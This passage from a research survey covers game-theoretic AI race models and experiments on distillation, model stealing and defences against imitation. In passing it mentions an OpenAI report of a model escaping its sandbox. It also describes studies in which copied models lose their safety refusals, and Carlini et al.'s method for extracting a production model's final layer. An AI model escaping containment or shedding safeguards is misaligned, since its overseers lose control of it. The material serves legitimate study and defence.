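Moving from private to public information raises the risk in three of the four rows. When capabilities are private, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak, and this quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the risk is high whenever the teams are close in capability. The exception is the row where enmity is moderate and cutting corners has a large effect. There, if capabilities are private, no team is strong enough to feel secure, so they all take risks, but a known lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to be completely safe.

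The no-information column is not a realistic option, though it looks attractive. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to having no information, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer that runs its models through many benchmarks now has a fair idea of its own capability, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information.

The most capable team wins in all three cases, so disclosure doesn't make the leader lose this race. It does raise the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The size of this effect also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, and *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 66.7% when capabilities are private, and making them public raises it only to 67.2%.

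### When luck helps decide the winner

Research is unpredictable, and a weaker laboratory sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the race. Two states choose safety levels as before, and each has a performance *k*, its capability minus its safety. State 1 now wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

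The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably the better-performing state wins. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that know they are closely matched take fewer precautions because a small gain in performance could decide the race. As luck becomes more important, giving up safety gains them less, and both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, the danger comes largely from states that know they are weak and gamble, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck becomes more important.

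So the two papers disagree less than their main results suggest. Disclosure tends to raise the risk when the race is decisive, enmity is high and the rivals turn out to be close in capability. It tends to lower the risk when luck matters a lot or when it reveals a wide capability gap. The threshold of 6 comes from one set of assumptions and should not be applied to real races. At the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

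It is hard to say how decisive the race in frontier AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that standard, the AI race has probably become more decisive since 2020, when many laboratories still doubted that larger models would work. But AI companies repeatedly overtake each other, and without a single finish they have less reason to risk everything to be first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that if the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, whatever they know about each other. This probably applies to AI, since companies in second and third place also run and release powerful models.

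Emery-Xu and colleagues' best historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have calmed this race, although the case involves bluffing as much as secrecy. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik spurred the Americans on. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it.

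A larger gap between the leader and the laggard doesn't always lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap increased the risk when enmity was high.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

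In these races each side chooses its safety level once, so neither can respond to the other. If the race continues over time, each side can offer to hold back for as long as the other does, which requires information about what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Both firms risk a disaster once the more advanced firm's deployed technology gets ahead of safety research. Each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys it, after a delay.

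A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build up a lead before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the rival takes six months to notice, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however short this delay is. When the risk is high enough, restraint is possible however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint is possible only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment.

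This supports disclosure, but not necessarily public release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could provide the information. Public releases are also a poor way to judge restraint, because a company that has released nothing for six months may have paused or may be hiding its best work.

More information can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a slightly earlier paper by the same two economists, considers two firms that can each stop developing for good, but only learn that the other has stopped after a random delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster. If each has moderate doubts about whether the other would ever stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping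 first becomes worthwhile again.

### Capabilities, methods and safety techniques

A developer can disclose what its model does without disclosing how it built the model. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) argues that these kinds of openness have different effects. Sharing science and source code brings competitors closer together, so that mainly computing power and data separate them. A developer with only a small lead cannot pause. If making an AI controllable took six more months after everything else was finished, a leader that did this work might lose its place to a less careful rival. It also could not choose a safe design that ran a hundred times slower.

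Openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, but he is less certain about openness regarding capabilities. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, and it might direct more money to safety when the danger is real. It might also worsen the race, though Bostrom cites only the model by Armstrong and colleagues for this effect.

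Copying can do more damage when the leader knows about it, because the leader may respond by cutting safety. In the two-team race with *e* = 1, public information and a leader at 1.5, if distillation raises the runner-up from 0.7 to 1.3, the leader cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. A leader that didn't know about the copying would have no reason to make that cut.

Safety findings are also difficult to share without revealing capabilities. When OpenAI described how a long-running model had broken out of its sandbox, it warned other developers about a failure they might encounter, but it also told them that a model could now work alone for long periods.

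Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends partly on who can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast AI with ordinary software, where publishing a flaw often helps because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Some other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Sometimes the published knowledge doesn't help with defence at all, as with how to enrich uranium, which helps a country build a bomb but not protect itself from one.

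Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and people cannot easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. Even a tool for detecting AI-generated content can help an attacker, who can train a system to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

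Findings about unintended behaviour are better suited to publication than findings about how to misuse a model, because developers can often prevent accidents by changing the technology itself. A Chinese laboratory that learns why an American model escaped its sandbox can fix its own model, and has good reason to. The form of disclosure also matters, because code mainly helps less skilled rivals, while weights help those with less computing power. The leading Chinese laboratories are probably skilled enough to rebuild the code from an explanation of the central idea, so withholding only the code would not slow them much.

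### How well the models fit public deployment

A public release informs every competitor at once, including those in the developer's own country. If all teams are equally hostile, the leader's safety in the public-information race depends only on its distance from the runner-up. So if American companies hold the first two places, telling a Chinese company in third place makes no difference. When hostility varies, a more hostile foreign rival can affect the leader's safety more than a closer domestic one. Suppose a domestic rival trails by 0.2 and has an enmity of 0.25, while a foreign rival trails by 0.4 and has an enmity of 1. Under the Δ/*e* rule, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8 if it faced only the domestic rival, but the foreign one lowers it to 0.4.

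Disclosure through deployment is also partial and one-sided. Rivals see what one company sells and what it chooses to report, and may know little about its stronger internal models. They could assume the product is the company's best model and slow down, or imagine that it has a much better one and speed up, as the United States did when it overestimated Soviet missiles. The race models don't cover this well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which asks when states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, leaves each side's uncertainty about the gap to future work.

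These models fix the number of teams in advance, but awareness can also bring in new competitors. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a state unaware that superintelligence might offer a decisive military advantage would have no motive to race for it. With public information, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%, a much larger change than going from private to public information causes. This effect of awareness matters less for the United States and China, which are already racing, than for countries that have yet to decide whether to race.

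The model's most important omission is that deployment produces and spreads knowledge about safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a given level of safety always slows a developer by the same amount. Suppose that developers learn from released models how to get the same safety with half the slowdown. In the formulas, this has the same effect as doubling μ. For the case in the first row of the table, disclosure alone raises the risk from 33% to 42%, but disclosure combined with this improvement lowers it to 23%. Reducing the slowdown by about a quarter would cancel the harm from disclosure. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this race a moderate improvement in safety methods can outweigh that harm. The improvement has to reach the developers who are racing, so a company that learns from its users and keeps the lessons to itself provides less of this benefit.

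Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the burden of safety work for real AI companies, and these values cannot be derived from the theoretical models. Experiments on how people play such games can help a little. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race where each player repeatedly chooses between safe development, which moves it forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 but adds to the risk of losing everything. Such experiments can test whether players behave as the theory predicts, but not how a company's managers respond when a competitor announces a better model. To study that, researchers would need companies' records of how long they tested each model, which safety work they dropped or postponed, and what they knew about their rivals at the time.

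## Experiments on training one model from another's answers

In the race models, the modeller chooses how much distillation raises the runner-up's capability. Researchers measure the actual gain by training one AI model, the student, on another's answers and testing it before and after. Most of these experiments use small students and school mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### From prompts to a trained student

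Distillation begins with choosing prompts. A laboratory that wants a model to be better at math needs problems that the teacher model can solve and the student model mostly cannot. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes Interconnects, says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that such a collection usually has around a million prompts.

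The laboratory then collects the teacher's replies, which may be bare answers, worked solutions or summaries of reasoning traces, and discards the wrong or garbled ones. This filtering can make little difference. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) let a teacher try each problem eight times and kept one correct solution. Students trained on these solutions scored at most about one percentage point higher than students trained on a single unchecked reply per problem.

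The laboratory then trains the student on the remaining replies with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning in which a program grades the student's own attempts. The improved student can write better solutions than the ones it started from, so the laboratory can use them to start another round of training. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, went through three such cycles.

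The fine-tuning step can have either of two objectives. Write *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *p*ₛ(*y*|*x*) for the student's probability. In the original form of distillation, training minimises the distance between the two distributions,

D(*p*ₜ‖*p*ₛ) = Σ *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) log [*p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) / *p*ₛ(*y*|*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is zero only if the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. In practice, training compares the models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it needs the teacher's probability for every token that could come next. Commercial APIs mostly withhold these numbers.

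The other objective needs only text. Given collected answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training maximises

Σ log *p*ₛ(*yᵢ*|*xᵢ*),

which makes the student as likely as possible to write what the teacher wrote. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher would continue with "multiply" 60% of the time, "add" 30% and "divide" 10%. With the full distribution, the student learns all three figures at once. From one written solution, it learns only that the teacher wrote "multiply" this time.

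Javaheri and colleagues prove that if the teacher's answers are ordinary random samples, training on their text changes the student, on average, in exactly the same direction as training on the teacher's full probability distribution. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes copying noisier, but a copier can reduce the noise by collecting more answers. The copier still cannot learn from samples what the teacher almost never writes.

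### What worked solutions add

Training one model on another's answers seems to transfer narrow skills more easily than broad ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's replies picked up its confident style and impressed human raters, but closed little of the gap in knowledge and ability except on tasks that the replies covered well. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a distilled open model needed only 2,000 examples to match GPT-4o at extracting from radiology reports how recent a brain haemorrhage was.

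In 2023, models trained on another model's answers had mostly copied finished replies. The view of copying changed when the models being copied began to show their reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a strong open model on a small, carefully chosen set of problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and it became good at competition mathematics.

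In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning traces help when training one model from another. They trained a student model, Meta's open 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B, either on questions and answers alone or on traces from one of three commercial models. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The traces were the summaries the companies show customers, not the full hidden reasoning. The scores are averages over three runs.

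| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the traces. On MATH, the traces added one to five points to the gain from the answers alone. A plausible explanation is that a small model can already do each step of a grade-school problem but doesn't write the steps out in order, and the traces teach it to. Many steps in a competition problem are beyond it, so seeing them in order helps much less. If that is right, the traces mostly brought out ability the student already had.

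The GSM8K gain is also probably smaller than it looks. A model not trained to answer questions can fail because it doesn't stop writing or because the marking program cannot find its answer. Javaheri and colleagues report that the same untrained Llama model scored 0.8% on GSM8K in one experiment and 21.1% in another with a somewhat different set-up. A student that goes from 21% to 54% has still learned a lot, but its final score is about two and a half times its starting score, rather than almost seventy times.

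The three commercial models were no better as teachers than a free one. In the main experiments of *The Distillation Game*, the same student learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. A rival that wanted these skills in 2026 could have downloaded the free model and learned from that. Section 1 counts as leakage only what a rival could not have learned elsewhere, so almost none of the student's gains from the commercial models qualify. A fairer test would use a skill that only a frontier model has.

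### When a better teacher gives worse lessons

Training on a more capable teacher model's answers can make a student model worse. Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on solutions from several teachers. Before this training, it averaged 70.0% on three mathematics tests. Its average rose to 80.1% with solutions from a related 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and to 80.4% with solutions from a related model of its own size. It fell to 54.4% with solutions from Qwen3-14B, a newer-generation model. Lambert reports that large open projects have also struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and often do best with a smaller, unexpected one.

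Part of the difficulty may be that the student cannot easily imitate the teacher's way of reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 5,000 examples from published coding sessions with Fable 5 and trained another model to write, for each answer, the kind of reasoning that Qwen models produce. Wang then trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student on Fable 5's answers with the original reasoning, and another on the same answers with the rewritten reasoning. The second copy scored higher on two tests of short programming problems, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+.

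The result is only suggestive. Each score comes from a single training run, and the difference on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164. The student trained on the original reasoning was also unstable. Its score reached 66.5% partway through training, fell to 33.5% and then recovered. Wang does not give the student's score before training, so the total gain from Fable 5 is unknown. Style also may not explain the difference. Wang describes the original reasoning as Fable 5's real traces, but Fable 5's API returns at most a summary, and rewritten reasoning might beat a summary simply by being more complete. Wang also has an interest in the outcome, since the paper promotes a service that sells such rewritten data.

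Other evidence suggests that reasoning written to reach an already known answer is poor training material. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematical problems in two ways. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only solutions with the right answer and trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set.

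The copy that learned from ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on a 500-problem version of MATH, almost exactly what the model had scored before. The copy that learned from explanations fitted to the answer scored 78.9%. On AIME, a much harder competition, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Programming scores also fell, by 9.5 points on MBPP+ and 9.2 on HumanEval+, the tests that Wang used. Scores didn't fall on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which don't require the student to work anything out.

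Lee and colleagues traced most of the damage to asking the model to justify the answer, rather than to showing it the answer. When the model could still see the answer but received a neutral instruction, the score stayed at about 94%. When asked to justify a known answer, the model tended to state it near the start and then argue towards it, and students learned to do the same. Training only on explanations that gave the answer early produced a score of 64.2%. Deleting the one line where each of those explanations first stated the answer raised the score to 88.8%.

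Differences in what the two papers compared help reconcile their results. Lee and colleagues compared fitted explanations with the student's own honest attempts, which already matched its style. Wang compared them with another model's reasoning, which was in a style unfamiliar to the student. Wang's program had also been trained on genuine traces, so it may have avoided giving the answer away early. Another method that Wang tried often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and the student trained with that method scored 3.7% on HumanEval+. Each paper's results indicate that a rival that collects ten times as many answers will not necessarily learn ten times as much, and may learn nothing.

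### The starting-point argument

Lambert argues that distillation mostly gives a laboratory a starting point. The laboratory uses another model's answers early on to show its own model what good reasoning in some area looks like. It then has to generate and filter more data and run reinforcement learning at length, which produces most of the final performance. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before companies expanded reinforcement learning, and that it still helps most when a laboratory enters a new field, such as research-level physics problems, where American models are far ahead.

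Reinforcement learning does need a model that sometimes succeeds, because it can only reward successes that occur. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training gives it 64 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁴, or about 0.6%, so it would almost never have a success to learn from. If a few copied solutions raise its success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 96%.

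A rival doesn't necessarily need a foreign model's answers to train a model to reason. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without any example traces. R1-Zero was less polished than R1, but it could reason. Laboratories can also train a model on the best of its own attempts, or pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do.

Javaheri and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained small models on the same questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one and then the other. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests. Its last column shows how much the teacher model added for a laboratory that would do reinforcement learning anyway.

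| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Added by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 |

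Distillation alone raised the score of the Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters by 27 points. Reinforcement learning alone would have raised it by 30, and the teacher added only half a point to that, so an experiment that stopped after distillation would overstate the teacher's contribution. A difference of half a point could be noise. The teacher added more for the Llama and Gemma students, though the amount varied. The Llama student gained 6.2 points in one experiment, but 3.6 with another teacher and harder problems. Qwen models had probably seen far more worked mathematics before the experiment began, so the pattern fits Lambert's view that copying helps most where a laboratory is weak.

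Another of their measurements fits it less well. They gave each model up to 128 attempts at a problem and checked whether any was correct, a rough measure of what the model can do at all. Distillation raised this figure more than reinforcement learning did, probably because the two have different objectives. Distillation heavily penalises a student for ruling out anything the teacher might write, so the student gives some probability to more kinds of solution. Reinforcement learning concentrates on solutions that already work. A copied start may therefore affect which problems the student can ever learn to solve, as well as how soon it solves them.

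The value of copying also depends on how well a laboratory runs its own training. Among 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one trained with state-of-the-art reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, one distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 91.4%, and one trained with a weaker reinforcement-learning recipe averaged 85.1%. A laboratory with the weaker recipe would have done better to copy R1. The leading Chinese laboratories are probably closer to the state-of-the-art recipe, if Interconnects is right about their training systems.

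The clearest evidence against the starting-point argument would come from training two copies of a large model with the same total computing power, one with a frontier teacher's traces and one without, until neither improved further. If the copy trained on the traces stayed well ahead across many fields, the teacher would have supplied more than a starting point. It would also count against the argument if Chinese laboratories lost access to American models and then fell further behind than their shortage of chips could explain.

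The argument would also weaken if the teacher model mattered in the later stages of training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says distillation can serve several parts of training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that this helped much, because such grading is unreliable, the number of requests was small, and using the strongest models as graders at full scale would cost too much. No published experiment settles how much a frontier model helps as a grader.

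Even if Lambert is right, a starting point can be valuable. Interconnects describes copying as a shortcut to more computing power, since the teacher's owner has already paid for the work behind each answer, and getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A laboratory that could have entered a new field on its own may still save months by copying. This saving is often what people mean when they call distillation serious, and it is compatible with the view, common among those who call distillation minor, that Chinese progress would continue without it.

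### Whether safeguards survive copying

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation rarely check whether the student model acquires the teacher's safeguards along with its skills. They usually test only whether the student can do the teacher's tasks. If safeguards did transfer, leakage would at least spread some caution along with the capabilities.

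In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used 25,000 of the replies to fine-tune Llama-3 8B, at a cost of about $12. None of the training examples involved a refusal. They then gave harmful medical requests to Meditron, the fine-tuned Llama and an untuned copy of Llama, and used an automatic classifier to judge the responses.

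| Share of responses judged unsafe | 50 handwritten requests | 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-3 8B | 46% | 47.7% |
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% |
| Student | 86% | 65.3% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that the student acquired the teacher's medical ability but not its safeguards, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Meditron was no safer than the untuned Llama on either set, so by this measure it had little caution for the student to learn. The student became less safe than the model it started from, which suggests that fine-tuning on thousands of helpful replies reduced Llama's own caution. Training on medical answers written by doctors might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

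It is also unclear how closely the student copied Meditron. On one measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to ordinary questions were closer to Meditron's than the untuned model's were, but on another they were further away. The safety scores are hard to interpret, because Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten requests, yet the classifier judged 66% of its responses unsafe. Either the classifier flagged many refusals, or the two measures define a refusal differently.

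A more controlled experiment shows how a safeguard can get lost. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teacher models to refuse any request containing certain words and otherwise to behave normally. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests. Student models then learned from the teachers' responses to everyday instructions, which included none of the planted refusals.

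Students that trained on the teachers' text almost never picked up the refusal, and their refusal rate rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points. When students instead matched the teachers' full probability distributions on the same kind of instructions, their refusal rate rose by 57 points. However, when the teachers had been trained for a science exam, both kinds of student improved by about three points on average, even though the students' training data had nothing to do with the exam.

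The difference between the two objectives matters here because the tendency to refuse slightly changed the teacher's probabilities even when the teacher wrote an ordinary reply, but the changes were too small to show in sampled text. Someone who copies a commercial model usually has only the text. If the copier asks only harmless questions or discards refusals, the student has very little to teach it when to refuse. However, a refusal tied to a few arbitrary words is an artificial stand-in for a real safeguard, which responds to the meaning of a request and may also influence many ordinary replies. Some commercial safeguards are separate filters around the model, and a student doesn't acquire those by learning from the model's answers.

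Broader dispositions sometimes carry over. *Imprinting* (2026) trained one student model on a teacher that accepted risks of harm to people and another on a teacher that avoided them. Faced with the same choice, the first student accepted the risk and the second took the safer option. A copied model may therefore inherit some of its teacher's broader dispositions while losing its specific refusals. A rival that wants a safe product would still have to add and test its own safeguards, but one that doesn't may be spared the work of removing the original model's refusals.

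### How far small experiments reach

These experiments mostly used student models with between half a billion and nine billion parameters, trained on a few thousand to 25,000 examples. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the first three copying campaigns it made public. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters, so even the best comparison of the two methods covers only models far smaller than frontier models.

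These small experiments could understate or overstate how much a frontier laboratory's model would gain from another model's answers. Larger students may learn more from a good teacher. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), a student with 70 billion parameters gained more from a frontier model than one with 8 billion did. But a frontier laboratory's model already has most of the abilities that students learned in these experiments, so it may have less to gain. The Qwen students, for example, gained least from a teacher because they were already good at mathematics.

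The tasks differ even more than the sizes. A GSM8K problem takes a few lines of arithmetic, and any capable model can teach it. Rivals are more likely to want skills such as repairing a large software project, where a session contains hundreds of actions, many of them mistakes that the teacher later corrects. Wang's student models did learn from such sessions, but the tests were short, self-contained programming problems. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that the gain from any real campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill and the laboratory. A percentage from a school mathematics test doesn't show how many months of progress a company like DeepSeek would gain.

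## Experiments on probing hidden models and blocking imitation

A rival can query a released model to find out how its developer built it, without training a model on its answers. Researchers have recovered exact facts about hidden models this way, though these facts are of little use to a company that wants to build one. A model's skills are harder to protect. Several groups have tested whether developers can sell a model to everyone and still keep rivals from copying what it can do.

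### Reading a model's structure from its answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied prediction models on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, partly by solving equations. Suppose a bank's model takes *n* facts about a loan applicant, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and returns the probability *p* that the applicant will default. In a common type of model,

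ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

The customer chooses the facts and sees *p*, so the only unknowns are the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Each query gives one linear equation, so with 20 facts, 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. If the service returns only "will default" or "won't default", an attacker has no equations to solve but can still train a copy on those verdicts, which is an early form of distillation. Tramèr and colleagues found that this works less well than solving the equations.

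A large language model has too many layers for anyone to solve for all its weights like this, but its last step is linear. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling. Before it writes the next token, a model represents the text so far as a list *h* of *d* numbers, called its hidden layer. It multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W* and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary:

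*z* = *Wh*.

Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*, and *d* is much smaller than the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of tokens. If a customer collects many lists and sets them side by side in a matrix, the matrix's rank cannot exceed *d*. The rank is the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a mixture of the others. In a toy model with five tokens and a hidden layer of two numbers, each query returns five scores, but every list after the second is a mixture of the first two. The customer keeps querying until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones, and the rank at that point is the width of the hidden layer.

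The collected lists also reveal *W*, except for an ambiguity that no query can remove, because multiplying *W* by an invertible matrix and *h* by its inverse leaves every score unchanged. Carlini and colleagues recovered all of *W*, up to this ambiguity, for OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and confirmed that their hidden layers were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, respectively. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its *W* would cost less than $2,000.

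*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of this risk. Rivals probably lost little from the restriction. The last layer turns a model's internal representation into words, but many other layers compute that representation. The width helps a rival guess how large a model is and what it costs to run, which is modest capability information. But engineers choose the width when they design their own model, and every open-weight model reveals its width. A rival that wants to copy a model's skill doesn't need to know its width, because distillation requires no knowledge of the teacher's architecture, as *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) points out.

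### Withholding or rewriting the reasoning

A defence against imitation has to make a model's answers less useful for training a student model without making them less useful to customers. Jiang tested nine versions of such defences, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The imitator sent the teacher 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks, once each, and trained the student on the answers. The table gives the strongest version of each defence, and its last column shows the accuracy an honest customer would get.

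| Defence | Student, math | Student, programming | Teacher, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Only the final answer, no working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 13% |

Removing the working was the only measure that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming is hard to protect because finished code contains its own logic. A developer can hide the steps of a calculation, but it has to give customers the code they buy.

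The results for mathematics are less clear than they look. The teacher had already solved each problem before the defence cut out the working, so its accuracy should not have fallen from 78% to 13%. The cut probably removed or garbled many correct answers as well. If so, the student learned from damaged answers, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company hides the working but delivers the right answer. Javaheri and colleagues also measured Qwen2.5-7B at 70.0% on their own math tests before any distillation, so the other defences may have failed only because the student had little to gain.

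Commercial providers usually replace the reasoning trace with a summary. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI does this for its o-series reasoning models and Anthropic for Claude 4. A student model can still learn from summaries, and Allouah and colleagues obtained their large gains on grade-school problems from summaries alone. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also partly recovered hidden reasoning through public interfaces. Libon and colleagues describe a further defence, revealed by a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's API could add made-up tool definitions to a session without telling the user, presumably so that a student model trained on the logs would learn to call tools that don't exist.

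A provider can also rewrite a model's reasoning so that it still makes sense but is less useful for training an imitator. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model to do the rewriting. They tested candidate instructions for it on stand-in student models and kept those that most reduced the students' performance. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K, the grade-school test, and MATH, the competition test. The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. Two adaptive imitators, one that paraphrased the traces and one that gave more weight to their key steps, did even worse.

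This defence may be weaker than it seems. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The rewriter had in effect deleted most of the reasoning, which would explain why paraphrasing it recovered nothing. One of the students, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 8.6% after training on the rewritten traces, not far above the 3.4% it scored in Allouah and colleagues' experiment after training on answers alone. The improvement in the teacher's accuracy would also be hard to repeat with frontier models. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had 120 billion, whereas a company protecting its best model has no better model to correct it.

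### Changing how the model picks its words

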